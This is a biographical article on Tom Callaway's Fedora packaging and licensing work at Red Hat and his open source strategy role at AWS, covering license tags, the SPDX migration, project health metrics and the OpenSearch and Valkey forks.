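# Tom "spot" Callaway: Fedora licensing, open source at AWS, and the debate over open source AI

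## Who is Tom Callaway, and what did he do at Red Hat?

Tom Callaway works on open source strategy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Many people in open source call him "spot", a nickname he has had since first grade. From 2001 to 2020 he worked at the Linux company Red Hat, which sponsors a community Linux distribution called Fedora. He led Fedora's engineering, chaired the committee that writes its packaging rules, and decided which software licenses it would accept. In 2024 he became a prominent critic of the Open Source AI Definition because it does not require developers to release their training data.

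People listen to Callaway on open source mainly because of his work on Fedora. For years he decided whether to accept particular licenses and packages, and other people had to work with his decisions. His biography for the 2024 FOSS Backstage conference describes the packaging and legal guidelines he helped write as "still (mostly) in use today".

### Source code, licenses and distributions

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read and edit. Computers usually run a translated version that is very hard to read or change, so a company can sell a program without sharing its source code. Even when the code is published, other people need permission to copy or change it, because copyright gives the author control over both. A license is the document that grants that permission.

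Open source software has source code that anyone may use, study, change and share under its license. "Free software" covers nearly the same programs, and "free" refers to the user's freedom, not the price. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licenses under it. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), an older nonprofit, maintains the free software definition and its own list of free and nonfree licenses. In a *Speaker Interview* for SCALE, the Southern California Linux Expo, Callaway described licenses as "clever legal hacks". The hack is using copyright, which normally restricts copying, to guarantee that people may copy.

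Linux itself is a kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware. A Linux distribution is a usable system made by collecting the kernel and thousands of other programs from unrelated authors and making them work together. It consists of packages, each a program bundled with the build instructions and metadata needed to install it. Fedora uses the RPM package format, which keeps the build instructions in a text file called the spec file. Packagers call a program's original authors its "upstream".

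In 2003, Red Hat had just canceled its early distribution, Red Hat Linux, and was starting on a commercial product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Three in One*. It set up Fedora to keep working with the community on a free edition. Fedora is upstream of the commercial product, as vakil, hankuoffroad and mikerkelly87 (2023) explain in *Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux*, a page of Fedora's documentation. Red Hat uses the community's work in a system that it sells to businesses by subscription, with support.

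### Red Hat in 2001, and a port for Sun's machines

Callaway dates his involvement in the open source community to 1997, when he attended the Linux Expo conference. During college he worked for a startup to pay his tuition. When it failed along with much of the technology industry, he dropped out and went to work at Red Hat full-time, according to his SCALE speaker biography, *Tom Callaway*. He started in customer support.

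In Sustain's *Being Willing to be Open* (2020), a podcast interview from after his move to AWS, Callaway said that when he joined Red Hat, it had no reasonable business model and made "more money selling hats on our website" than selling software. This is one employee's recollection nearly twenty years later, and he may have exaggerated for the joke. But it is consistent with Red Hat's own podcast episode *Linux, Shadowman, And Open Source Spirit*, in which the hosts say that the company early on sold customer support, updates and other things around the software, at a time when few people knew how to use Linux. Callaway concluded that a company that cannot work out how to "compete meaningfully with the software" will die, however good the software is.

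He also told Sustain that Red Hat's employment contracts explicitly let employees own their open source work. "You own it," he said. "You can go out and do whatever you want." He considered this one of the unusual things about the company. In 2001, he used his spare time to revive something Red Hat had dropped.

Sun Microsystems built workstations and servers around its own SPARC processors. Software compiled for ordinary PCs does not run on them, so a Linux distribution that supports SPARC has to rebuild its packages and fix whatever breaks. Red Hat ended its SPARC support with Red Hat Linux 6.2, according to the Fedora Project's *Fedora SPARC*. Callaway founded the Aurora SPARC Linux Project to continue that support. The project needed a new name because he could not legally call the result Red Hat Linux.

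The first batch of packages came out on November 5, 2001. Callaway had built all of them on his own Sun workstation. In the announcement, *Build 0.1 of the Aurora SPARC project is loose!* (2001), he warned off average users, asked for volunteers to find out why one program kept crashing, and added, "I wouldn't bet on any of the kernel packages booting." He sent it from his Red Hat address, with a note that the opinions were his and not his employer's.

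Aurora lasted more than eight years, usually some way behind the system it copied. When Callaway (2006) announced *Aurora Build-2.0*, it matched Fedora Core 3, and the developers were already turning to versions 5 and 6. He explained the whole effort with "Because we can." In April 2010 a frustrated user begged the project to make Aurora usable again. Callaway, signing as spot (2010), replied that the user was right and that the project should retire Aurora. Fedora now offered the infrastructure for a port and permission to use its name, so Aurora became Fedora SPARC. It reached a beta of Fedora 12 and halted in 2012 for lack of people.

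SPARC also brought him to Fedora. On November 2, 2003, two days before the first Fedora release, Callaway (2003) told the project's developers in *Self Introduction* that his goal was to advance Linux on SPARC. He offered to help with testing, preferably on SPARC, and had no particular packages to push. Under the heading about why anyone should trust him, he wrote "Red Hat trusts me", with a smiley.

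### The packaging rules

By then he was a sales engineer, handling the technical side of selling to customers, so his early packaging work for Fedora was a sideline. He did that job for five years, and Red Hat named him its sales engineer of the year for both 2005 and 2006, according to SCALE's *Tom Callaway* (2012).

Fedora was at first split into Fedora Core, which Red Hat employees maintained, and Fedora Extras, to which volunteers could add packages. Callaway sat on the Extras steering committee and took charge of packaging standards. In a February 2005 message, *Introduction* (Callaway, 2005), he called himself "the sucker who volunteered" and said he wanted to find out what packagers already did, write it down and fix the problems, without overhauling anything. Two days later he posted a first draft of a *Naming Policy* (2005), with at least two sections missing.

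Within about a year the job was too big for one person. In May 2006, in the discussion *Governing body to handle package guideline issues* (2006), Callaway wrote that he had been doing the work "since day one" and wanted to stay involved, but that a group should make the decisions because he "scale[s] poorly". The next day he agreed to lead the group, which became the Fedora Packaging Committee.

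The current *Fedora Packaging Guidelines*, which govern how packagers turn other people's programs into packages, list Callaway as their original author, though committee members have changed them a great deal since. They cover what to call a package, how to state its license, which processors it has to support and where its files may go. For example, no package may put files in a user's home directory, because changing files there could destroy the user's data. A packager who cannot follow a rule that says "should" has to write down the reason in the spec file, and departing from one that says "must" requires the committee's approval.

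The committee could be strict. Callaway moderated its meeting on June 29, 2006, where ten members attended and any decision needed six votes. The minutes, Fedora Project's *Fedora Packaging Committee Meeting* (2006), record that draft rules for packages in the programming language Ruby got exactly six, which lifted a hold on those packages. Rules for PHP, the language behind many websites, got five votes in favor, none against, and five abstentions. The committee therefore placed a moratorium on all PHP packages and asked Callaway and another member, Jason Tibbitts, to resolve the open issues.

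The rule on conflicts, which Callaway first drafted on December 5, 2006, helps show why volunteers put up with such rules. If two unrelated projects each write a command named "trash", both packages try to put a file of that name in the same place, and a computer cannot hold both there. Without the rule, a packager could easily get around this with the "Conflicts:" field, which makes the installer refuse to have both packages on one machine. The user would then have to decipher an error message, with no explanation of why the packages clash.

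Nobody can find all these clashes by testing. A distribution with 10,000 packages has almost 50 million possible pairs, and users install hundreds of packages. For every combination to work, each packager has to keep their package from conflicting with the others, including ones they have never heard of.

Callaway (2006) wrote in *Conflicts Draft Proposal* that packagers should "almost never" declare a conflict, though he expected the kernel to be a special case. The later *Conflicts Guidelines* generally forbids the Conflicts field and never allows an undeclared conflict. If two packages each provide a "trash" command, the packager should first ask the upstream developers to rename one, perhaps pointing out which project is older, and then raise the question with other distributions. Sometimes Fedora can rename the commands itself and let the system's administrator choose a default. The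 packager may use the field only as a last resort, when neither upstream project's developers will agree to a change, the technical workarounds fail and there is no clear case for having both programs installed. Both packages must then include the field.

The guidelines also cover a subtler mistake, using "Conflicts:" where "Requires:" is needed. Suppose a game needs version 1.2.3 or later of a library called libbar. A packager might declare that the game conflicts with older versions. That keeps out an old libbar, but it also lets someone install the game without libbar, and then the game does not work. The correct entry is "Requires: libbar >= 1.2.3". Callaway suggests that packagers ask whether their package would still work without the other one. "Conflicts:" can be the right field only if it would.

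This rule took five months to go from draft to announcement. Too few members came to the online meeting to hold a vote, so Callaway asked for votes by email. The steering committee, which had to ratify new guidelines, accepted the rule in April 2007, as Tibbitts (2007) reported in *Summary of the 2007-04-17 Packaging Committee meeting*. Callaway (2007) announced it to developers on May 7. Revisions continued until at least October 2012.

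### Running Fedora engineering

Fedora became Callaway's day job around 2008, and he was Fedora Engineering Manager for seven years. In a statement for a Fedora Board election, he described the job as leading a team of full-time Fedora contributors at Red Hat and acting as a liaison between the company and the community. Fedora's volunteers, who far outnumbered his team, did not work for him.

Callaway served three consecutive elected terms on the Fedora Board, then the project's governing body, between 2007 and 2011, according to his page on the project's wiki, *Tom 'spot' Callaway*. As a candidate, he said he wanted to encourage "a community of contributors rather than simply one of consumers". By his count, he had more than 250 packages in Fedora at the time, though he had no packages to propose when he joined in 2003. He had also written Fedora's guidelines for secondary architectures,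 the category of processors that included Fedora SPARC, and was Fedora's contact with Red Hat's lawyers, a role that included his license reviews.

While still in that post, he wrote *Raspberry Pi Hacks* (O'Reilly, 2013) with Ruth Suehle, a Red Hat colleague who led Fedora's marketing team. The book is a collection of tips for building things with the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that runs Linux.

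### University outreach

By early 2015 Callaway had moved to University Outreach, a team in the office of Red Hat's chief technology officer, and he later led it. Its members traveled to campuses around the United States and talked with teachers, administrators and students about getting open source into undergraduate courses, where they found surprisingly little of it. They did no recruiting. *The scarcity of college graduates with FOSS experience* (Willis, 2016) reports a talk in which Gina Likins, who worked on the team, described the obstacles ("FOSS" stands for free and open source software). Degree programs were already full, and few instructors had any experience with open source. The standard computer science curriculum guidelines ran to 518 pages and mentioned open source once, as an elective.

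One remedy was a workshop for professors, the Professors' Open Source Software Experience, which Red Hat started in 2009 and which later ran on grants from the US National Science Foundation. In 2017 Red Hat honored 21 instructors who had taken part. Callaway, as head of outreach, praised them for giving students work on real projects that they could show to employers. He also noted that they had released their teaching materials under open source licenses, so other instructors could use them.

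The last department his SCALE biography lists is Employment Brand, the usual name for the team that promotes a company to job candidates. He left Red Hat in 2020, after 19 years, and joined AWS.

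## How did he decide which licenses Fedora could accept?

Callaway, who is not a lawyer, read the licenses himself, consulted Red Hat's lawyers and the FSF, and then told packagers what Fedora could ship. He had been doing the job for more than ten years when he gave his 2017 talk *A discussion of Fedora's Legal state*. In the abstract, he called himself "a well informed hacker" and wrote that he did everything he could to avoid telling people "no" without a very good reason.

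He had to check whether a license gave people enough freedom and whether they could legally combine the program with others. Many programs in Fedora use the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets people change and share a program as long as recipients get the source code and the same rights. The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is a milder version, mostly for libraries. Some open source licenses have conditions that the GPL does not allow, so nobody may distribute a program that mixes code under both. The BSD and MIT licenses require little more than keeping the copyright notice, and their usual versions are compatible with the GPL.

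### The 2007 audit

Callaway's *Fedora Extras License Audit* (2007) called for volunteers to check the licenses of about 2,550 source packages in Fedora Extras. The audit of Fedora Core was already complete. He wanted to find any packages whose licenses did not meet Fedora's standards, make sure the license tags were accurate, and get rid of tags like "BSD-ish" and "Distributable" wherever possible.

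The license tag in a package's spec file states the license of the package's contents, but it has no legal force. If a packager writes "BSD" for a program whose author forbids commercial use, the author's terms still apply, and Fedora may be shipping software it should not.

Callaway knew of no easy way to script the audit, so someone had to open each package's source code and work out which licenses applied. He joked that he would finish in 2013 if he worked alone. A package can have one license in a file at the top level, another in the comments of some source files, and a third in files that the author copied from elsewhere. When a reader asked what volunteers needed to know, Callaway said they had to be able to read English, unpack a source package and search its text. They did not really need to understand licensing, since they could ask him. He expected most packages to be fine, but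 he had already caught a few with the wrong license.

The license tag "Distributable" had to be dropped because it showed only that people could pass a program on, not whether they could change it. In *License* (Callaway, 2007), his July 2007 proposal for new tags, Callaway wrote that the word was incorrect in virtually all the packages that used it. "BSD-ish" presumably meant that a license resembled the BSD license, but two "BSD-ish" packages could have quite different terms. When Fedora's steering committee ratified the new policy on August 2, Callaway explained in *Licensing guidelines changes* (Callaway, 2007) that he needed specific tags for faster audits and compatibility checks.

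In August 2007, for example, Callaway (2007) spent a morning auditing the main collection of files in TeX Live, a large typesetting system. Most were under acceptable licenses, but he found a set of fonts that nobody was allowed to modify, more font files under another nonfree license, a file whose author forbade commercial use without permission, and two files under an old license that he considered nonfree. TeX Live's own policy excludes such material, so he assumed that people had included it by accident. Even without those files, the correct license tag would have nine entries. He blocked the package until someone cleaned it up.

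### Good and bad licenses

When the audit began, Fedora accepted any license on the OSI's list or on one of the FSF's lists of free licenses. Callaway thought these lists covered 99% of cases. The rest were licenses that the FSF had approved but not listed on its website, so packagers could not look them up. Callaway knew which ones they were and promised to write them down.

Callaway (2007) first drafted the resulting page on May 30. It sorted licenses into "good" and "bad", with another table for undecided cases. For each good software license, it gave a short name for the license tag and, where known, whether the license was compatible with GPL versions 2 and 3. Nothing in Fedora was supposed to use a bad license. Most of the bad ones were nonfree, though a few were merely obsolete. Later versions included brief explanations. The Amazon Software License was bad because of a "clear field-of-use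 restriction" (a limit on what people may use the software for), and the Ubuntu Font License was described as "Poorly written".

The OSI had approved some of the licenses on the bad list. On August 6, 2007, the packager Ville Skyttä (2007) pointed out that one of them was the original Artistic License, which came from the developers of the programming language Perl. Callaway said that the Fedora Board would have to decide. The next day, in *Licensing guidelines suggestions*, Callaway (2007) wrote that the license was far too vague and its intent unclear. He added that Perl's developers had agreed with the criticism and produced version 2.0, which was free and compatible with the GPL.

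Twenty minutes later, Callaway asked more generally whether Fedora should accept licenses that the OSI approves but the FSF considers nonfree. He thought it should not, partly because the FSF also lists licenses that fail its criteria. The OSI lists only those that pass, so a packager cannot tell whether it rejected a missing license or never considered it. He also said that the FSF had been extremely helpful to Fedora, so he was inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt. These are reasons to trust the FSF's process, but they do not show that it was right about any particular license.

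Rahul Sundaram, another Fedora contributor, replied that this amounted to dropping the OSI's list. He thought Fedora would be safer relying on its own list, in case the FSF "acts up" or accepts a license that Red Hat's lawyers do not want to deal with. Callaway agreed and proposed that Fedora draw on both organizations' lists but approve only the licenses on its own page, because the two lists conflicted. Since he maintained that page, this gave him a good deal of power over which licenses Fedora accepted.

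By January 2010 his position on the OSI was firmer. In *amap license*, Callaway (2010) told a questioner that a license must be free under the FSF's definition and that OSI approval was "irrelevant to Fedora". He argued that effectively all free licenses also meet the OSI's criteria, but that the OSI had approved some poorly worded licenses that were not free. His main example was again the original Artistic License.

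He added that a license's text alone does not always determine whether it is free. Fedora considered the Sendmail license free only if the copyright holder was Eric Allman, Sendmail Inc. or the University of California, because they had made their intent clear.

Put together, his posts and the licensing page give roughly this procedure:

1. Work out what kind of material it is. Software and fonts had to be free under the FSF's definition. Content, such as pictures and music, could be under a license that forbids modification, as long as that was the only restriction. Firmware had an exception of its own.
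2. Find the license in the source code. If the author offers a choice of licenses, one good license is enough, and Fedora distributes the program under that one.
3. Look the license up on Fedora's page. If it is good, put its short name in the tag. If it is bad, remove the files it covers, leave out the package, or ask the upstream developers to change the license.
4. If the license is not on the page, send the full text to Callaway, or in later years to Fedora's legal mailing list. He would check it against the free software definition, with help from the FSF or Red Hat's lawyers, and put it in one of the tables.
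5. Check for other legal problems. A good license does not help if a patent prevents people from using the code. Callaway (2007), in *What do we think of this?*, wrote that "Fedora won't break US law", which is why users had to go elsewhere for software to play MP3s and DVDs.

Most Perl packages avoided the Artistic License problem at step 2, because Perl and most of its add-ons offer a choice between that license and the GPL. One encryption package still had the problem, and removing it from Fedora would have meant also removing a second package that depended on it. Callaway asked the packager, Paul Howarth, to find out whether the upstream developers would relicense the encryption package, and Howarth filed the request the same day.

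Step 1 could also be difficult. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the HTML standard, did not let people modify its documents. Fedora accepted that restriction for content but not for code, and documentation could arguably be either. Callaway decided that it "comes too close to code for my tastes" and put the W3C's documentation license on the bad list. Daniel Veillard, a Red Hat developer, was disturbed that Fedora could not ship any of the W3C's specifications. He thought the W3C's real concern was other people passing off altered versions as the official standard, which a trademark could prevent. Callaway had already suggested working around the problem by putting the documents online and linking to them from the package.

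Much of this depended on judgment, according to Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer who worked on Fedora's licensing rules after Callaway. Fedora relied mainly on the free software definition as the FSF interpreted it, but it had to rule on many licenses that the FSF never addressed, and in a few cases it disagreed with the FSF or the OSI (Fontana, 2022). Fontana wrote that Fedora's interpretations went "far beyond what the FSF had done", and that most of them were undocumented. Packagers could quickly check on Callaway's page whether a license was allowed, but they often could not find out how he had decided.

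### The firmware exception

Many devices, such as Wi-Fi cards, need firmware, a program that runs on the device's own chip. Manufacturers often provide it only in compiled form and forbid anyone to change it, so it is not free software. But without it, a user's Wi-Fi might not work after they installed Fedora.

Fedora's rules, which Callaway set out on his licensing page, let packagers include such firmware under certain conditions. It could not be a program that runs on its own within Fedora, or a library for other programs. It had to be in separate files and be necessary either for some open source code to work or for Fedora to start up on a particular device. The license had to allow royalty-free use and some form of redistribution, but it could forbid modification and reverse engineering and limit the firmware to the hardware it was made for. Fedora also applied these conditions to the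 free data files that open source versions of games like Doom need to run.

Firmware that nobody may modify got the tag "Redistributable, no modification permitted". Callaway said the wording came from the Fedora Board, and he kept it although he wanted tags to be short.

Richard Stallman (2006), the FSF's founder, told Callaway in *FSF Response* that firmware is software: "Which processor the software runs on is just a detail." He considered firmware without source code to be neither free nor open source. But nearly every Linux distribution included some, and it was hard to remove, so the FSF was overlooking it for the time being. Stallman expected that to change as removal became easier. Fedora's exception is easiest to defend as a practical compromise, and the tag does not describe the firmware as free.

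### The Callaway short names

In July 2007, version 3 of the GPL was new, and the tag "GPL" had become a problem because packagers could use it without showing which versions of the license applied. Developers can combine code under "version 2 or any later version" with code under version 3, but they can't do this with code under version 2 only.

Callaway's system used the short name GPLv2 for software licensed under version 2 only, and GPLv2+ for software licensed under version 2 "or any later version". The text of the GPL is the same in both cases, so the packager has to look for those words in the source code or documentation. Authors usually put the GPL text in a file named COPYING, which Callaway told packagers not to trust in a message titled *GPL and LGPL not acceptable for Fedora!* (Callaway, 2007).

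Packagers joined the short names with "or" when the user could choose a license and with "and" when different files had different licenses. One of his examples is "Python and LGPLv2+ and BSD and (MPLv1.1 or GPLv2+)". In that package, some files are under the Python license, some are under the LGPL, one is under the BSD license, and one is under either the Mozilla license or the GPL, whichever the user chooses.

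The packager Ralf Corsepius voted against the proposal, arguing that it could not work without an office to maintain a register of tags. He compared it to requiring license plates on cars but letting the owners paint their own. Callaway (2007) replied in *License Tag Draft* that his licensing page was the register. He volunteered to lead its maintenance, which he had in effect been doing for more than a year. Within about a week of the policy taking effect, more than 1,000 packages had correct tags.

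Some of the short names covered several licenses. "BSD" covered many short, permissive licenses with similar wording or history, and "MIT" covered another large group. "LGPLv2" stood for both version 2 and version 2.1. Callaway had just banned "BSD-ish" for being vague, but he accepted these broad names because he was mainly interested in compatibility, and he usually split licenses up when it differed. The original BSD license, which requires a credit in advertising, is incompatible with the GPL, so it had its own tag, "BSD with advertising". The two common later versions are both compatible with the GPL, so he called both "BSD". Packagers could choose the right tag without comparing nearly identical texts, and they could still see whether two programs had compatible licenses.

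They could not see which license text applied, so anyone who needed the exact terms, for example to reproduce the right notice in a product, had to go back to the source code.

### The move to SPDX

Callaway stopped acting in his Fedora legal role around July 2020. Two years later, Fedora replaced his short names with SPDX identifiers, standard codes that each stand for one license text. Fedora's *SPDX License Phase 1* explains that the old names had never been a standard outside Fedora. The Linux kernel, Debian, openSUSE and FreeBSD had started to use SPDX. The new identifiers let people run ordinary auditing tools on Fedora's packages and produce a software bill of materials, which lists everything in a product. Fedora also stopped classifying licenses as "good" or "bad". Its *License Approval* page now uses "allowed" and "not-allowed", with separate categories such as "allowed-firmware".

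A program can convert some tags, such as "GPLv2+", which becomes "GPL-2.0-or-later". "BSD" is harder because it can refer to several licenses. Fedora's *Callaway-to-SPDX migration for existing packages* describes changing it to "LicenseRef-Callaway-BSD" as a stopgap, which is valid SPDX format but adds no information. Someone then has to read the license in the source code. If it has only the two standard conditions, the tag becomes "BSD-2-Clause". If it also forbids using the authors' names to promote products, the tag becomes "BSD-3-Clause". A package can contain both, as in Fedora's example of the terminal program tmux, where "ISC and BSD" becomes "ISC AND BSD-3-Clause AND BSD-2-Clause". The text may also be a less common license with its own code.

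"LGPLv2+" has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can mean "LGPL-2.0-or-later", "LGPL-2.1-or-later" or both, depending on the files.

Miroslav Suchý, who helped lead the migration at Red Hat, tried converting all 28,478 license tags automatically. It worked for 11,371 of them. Just over half (14,931) had more than one possible translation, and the rest produced errors. So for most packages, Callaway's names were not specific enough to identify the license.

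His list was still a useful starting point. Fedora's team searched current packages for each good license and matched it to an SPDX identifier where one existed. They sent SPDX the licenses that were in use but had no identifier, and SPDX accepted all of them, according to Fedora's *Updating License* page.

In early 2025, a member of Fedora's legal team put the migration at 99.60% complete. This overstates the progress because it counts tags with the stopgap prefix as done. Suchý (2026) reported in *SPDX Statistics* on February 27, 2026 that only 43 packages were still not in valid SPDX format, down from 108 in May 2025. But 1,639 of the 30,654 license tags, or about 5%, still needed proper conversion. Nearly all of those still had the "LicenseRef-Callaway" prefix, nearly six years after Callaway gave up the job.

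### His advice on new licenses

Callaway gave talks about this work for years and came to oppose writing new licenses. Fedora had reviewed more than 150 licenses when he gave *Licensing & DMCA* in Berlin in 2009. By February 2015 he had reviewed over 350, according to SCALE's *Understanding FOSS licenses (without a lawyer)* (2015), the abstract for a talk on "Why you should never, ever, ever write your own license". He told SCALE it would be "a good thing for the universe" if the talk stopped just one person from doing so.

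Callaway's 2017 talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels was subtitled "This is why I drink". Tom Yates wrote on the news site LWN (*This is why I drink*, 2017) that Callaway had fitted a 45-minute talk on Fedora's legal principles into 20 minutes.

Someone at each distribution has to read every new license, decide whether it is free and work out which other licenses it is compatible with. A mistake in the wording can also remain after everyone who could correct it is gone. Around the end of 2008, Callaway complained on his blog about code from 1985 whose license forbade selling it at a profit. In *Tom Callaway rants about licensing…justifiably so!*, the Open Source Initiative agreed with him and urged companies to put their old code under approved licenses in 2009. That was unlikely to help with this program, because the code had passed through several forks and bankrupt companies and Callaway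 saw almost no hope of finding out who owned it.

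## What has he done at Amazon Web Services?

Callaway advises AWS's product teams on using open source software, contributing to it and releasing their own. In 2024 he was a Principal Open Source Strategist on AWS's Open Source Strategy and Marketing team. In May 2026 his Fedora Project wiki page listed him on the same team as a Principal Open Source Evangelist. That may be an older title, because the page also lists him as reachable on freenode, a chat network that Fedora left in 2021.

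Most of what Callaway has said publicly about the job comes from one interview, *The New Builders*, published on June 3, 2024 by RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers. AWS sponsored the interview, and the interviewer, Rachel Stephens, remarked that Amazon had cleared Callaway to tell the story. It is therefore a good source on how AWS intends its open source work to run, but a weaker one on how well it runs. Callaway did agree that AWS had been scared of open source at the very beginning, and he said, "We have a lot to improve on still."

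### Advice without authority

AWS first treated open source as a legal and business risk. It needed to know where its employees were using open source code and whether they were following the licenses. An open source program office, part of an engineering organization, still does this compliance work and runs the tools that track the code.

Callaway works on a second team, which AWS created later to think about strategy. The team considers when AWS should release its own software, join a foundation, or merge its work into someone else's project. Callaway said they picked the name Open Source Strategy and Marketing only for its acronym, OSSM, which they pronounce "awesome". In 2024 the team was part of product marketing, although almost nobody on it had a marketing background. By the end of 2025 it belonged to the Developer Experience group, according to a teammate's blog post, Adventures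 in OSS's *2025 re:Invent* (2025).

Stormy Peters, who leads the team, said in the 2026 Heavybit podcast interview *Is AI Killing Open Source Software?* that about half of her staff help teams inside AWS with open source, while the other half handle events, blogging and social media.

At AWS, Callaway doesn't have the power he had at Fedora to keep a program out by putting its license on the bad list. Amazon divides its services among "two pizza teams", groups small enough to feed with two pizzas, and each team makes its own decisions. He told RedMonk that he cannot just announce the open source rules and expect everyone to follow them, so he has to convince each team on the merits.

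Callaway's team can tell a product team about the community behind an open source project it is thinking of relying on. If a team wants to release something, they can also show it what similar software exists. They have sometimes advised a team to add the missing features to an existing project, because a new one would compete with software that AWS's customers already liked. The product team makes the final decision, and Callaway did not say how often teams take the advice.

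He also considers open source communities his customers, including those that pay AWS nothing. AWS gives some of them credits to run their infrastructure on its cloud.

### How the team judges a project's health

Callaway's team includes a data group that builds dashboards on the open source projects AWS's services depend on. The group pays little attention to GitHub stars, which users of the code-hosting site can give to any project they like. Callaway said stars are easy to game and that some companies sell them.

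The team instead measures who is doing the work by counting commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. Callaway explained the "pony factor" as a check for anyone who made more than half of the commits in a given period. That is normal in a young project, but he said that in a mature one, that person is usually close to burning out, and the project would be in trouble if they "got on a pony and rode away into the sunset". The "elephant factor" is the same check for companies. If everyone who commits works for one company, the project is at risk when that company closes or its interests change.

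The pony factor and the elephant factor are both numbers under their standard definitions. Daniel Gruno introduced the pony factor at the Apache Software Foundation in 2015 as the smallest number of people who had together committed half of a project's code in the past two years, according to *The Pony Factor* (2022) by Bitergia, a company that analyzes software projects. Bitergia devised the elephant factor, also in 2015, by counting companies instead of people, as it explains in *Metric of the Month*. In both cases, a higher number means the project is safer. *Elephant Factor*, a reference page from CHAOSS, a community that standardizes such measures, uses the same formula, but its introduction mistakenly associates a high number with dependence on a few companies.

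*Contributor Absence Factor*, CHAOSS's page on the equivalent measure for individuals, gives an example in which eight people have made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 commits. Half of the 2,475 total is 1,237.5. The top contributor has fewer than that, but the top two have 1,433 between them, so the pony factor is 2.

Now suppose the three busiest people work for the same company and the other five work for five different ones. Their company has made 1,776 commits, or 72% of the total, so the elephant factor is 1. The project could probably cope if any one person left, but it would lose most of its development if that company stopped contributing.

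Callaway's version of the pony factor would not flag this project, because the busiest person made only 40% of the commits. He effectively checks only whether the factor is 1, which catches the worst cases but treats a project that depends on two people the same as one that depends on seven. Bitergia would mark a code library with a pony factor of 2 as risky.

Both measures also count a typo fix and a major feature as one commit each, and neither shows whether anyone answers questions. Peters told Heavybit that she looks at whether a project's members talk to each other and respond to bug reports and proposed changes.

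### OpenSearch and Valkey

AWS has a particular reason to worry about projects that one company controls. It sells hosted versions of open source programs, and the company behind a program may release the next version under a license that prevents this. Existing versions keep their old license, so anyone can continue the program as a separate project, called a fork. AWS forked Elasticsearch in 2021 and backed a fork of Redis in 2024. Callaway thinks the Redis fork went much better.

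Elasticsearch is a program for searching large amounts of data, and AWS had sold a hosted version since 2015. In January 2021 its developer, Elastic, announced that new versions of Elasticsearch and its companion program Kibana would move from the open source Apache license to a choice of Elastic's own license or the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires anyone who offers the program as a service to publish the source code of the whole service, including the software that manages it.

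Elastic blamed AWS for the license change, which it defended in a post titled *Amazon: NOT OK*. It had sued Amazon for trademark infringement, and the companies reached an agreement in February 2022, according to a note on the post. In a later post, Elastic said the problem was "the market confusion their offering was causing". Amazon's product was called Amazon Elasticsearch Service. Elastic also said it would have preferred to collaborate with Amazon.

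In its reply, *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, AWS wrote, "We didn't make them do anything." It argued that Elastic wanted to build a bigger business by stopping others from offering hosted Elasticsearch. To show that the SSPL was not open source, AWS quoted Fedora's verdict from 2019, when Callaway was still reviewing licenses there. AWS then forked the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch, and the fork became OpenSearch in April 2021, as Willison notes in *Elasticsearch is open source again*.

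Callaway told RedMonk that AWS wished it had been more deeply involved in the Elasticsearch community before the fork. AWS had given a more favorable account in its announcement, saying that it had sent all its changes to Elasticsearch back to the original project and linking to nine of them. By comparison, AWS counted more than 230 contributions in 2020 alone to Lucene, the search library inside Elasticsearch. Nine proposed changes are few for a company that had been selling the program for more than five years, so Callaway's regret seems justified.

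Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory for fast access. On March 20, 2024, the company that develops it announced that versions from 7.4 onward would be under the SSPL or a license of its own instead of the BSD license. Redis (2024) said that it sponsored "the bulk of development", while the largest cloud providers "commoditize" its investments and its community. Those providers would now have to agree on terms with Redis before offering the new versions. If Redis's employees made most of the commits, the project had an elephant factor of 1, the warning sign that Callaway's team looks for.

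This time one of the maintainers was an AWS engineer, Madelyn Olson, who had worked on Redis since 2018 and become a maintainer in 2020, according to TFiR, a technology news site. She was one of only two maintainers, out of five, who worked outside the Redis company, Techzine reports in *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*. Eight days after the license change, Redis contributors announced a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. AWS, Google, Oracle and Verizon supported it.

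Callaway said that AWS therefore "didn't have to do an OpenSearch for Redis". A community already existed, its members were as unhappy as AWS was, and AWS could ask how to help. He said this community "organically came into being". That understates AWS's part, since TFiR credits Olson with initiating the fork, but she did so as an established maintainer working with people from other companies. By Callaway's account, AWS had nobody in a comparable position at Elasticsearch.

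He was also speaking when Valkey was new. Stephens mentioned news about the project from that same day, so they probably recorded the interview around the end of March. Valkey has done well since. In 2026 AWS's *Valkey turns two* reported more than 225 contributors and over 100 million downloads through Docker, a common way of distributing server software. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the number of contributors is better evidence of a working community.

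AWS could have developed private versions of both programs, but Callaway gave a practical reason for continuing them in the open. He thinks even a company as large as AWS builds large software better when it works with outsiders who have different knowledge and different uses for the software.

The two forks also differed in who controlled them. Valkey started at a foundation, while OpenSearch did not move to one until September 2024, according to AWSInsider's *OpenSearch Changes Hands* (2024). The Linux Foundation announced that SAP and Uber had joined AWS as the new foundation's top-level members and that a technical steering committee would oversee the project. A few months earlier, Callaway had told RedMonk that a foundation is not "a magic wand" and that projects can succeed without one. He thinks a foundation is useful mainly because it shows outsiders that a company will share control,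 so that they can invest in the project and perhaps become maintainers.

Elastic was content with the outcome too. In August 2024 it added an OSI-approved license as a third option for Elasticsearch. It said the earlier license change had been painful but had worked, because Amazon was now "fully invested in their fork" and most of the confusion was gone. A fork does not resolve Redis's complaint, which was about money. AWS can offer Valkey without paying Redis, though it now has to help pay for Valkey's development.

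### Simple Contributions

Some of Callaway's work concerns what Amazon employees may release as open source. Red Hat let employees own their open source work, but Amazon is more cautious. He told RedMonk that Amazon used to focus on limiting risk and is now starting to encourage employees to take part in open source on their own time, depending on their team, role and work.

Under a policy called Simple Contributions, a team can let its members send bug fixes and other straightforward changes to outside projects without special approval. An engineer who finds a bug in a library that their service uses, for example, can then send a fix to the library's developers right away. Large new features still need a legal check.

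The policy removes an obstacle, since few people will go through an approval process to fix one line of code. It also helps with the problem Callaway identified at Elasticsearch, because people usually become maintainers after years of smaller contributions. He said the policy had made things better for many employees but gave no figures. Each team decides whether to adopt it.

### Talks and Fedora work since 2020

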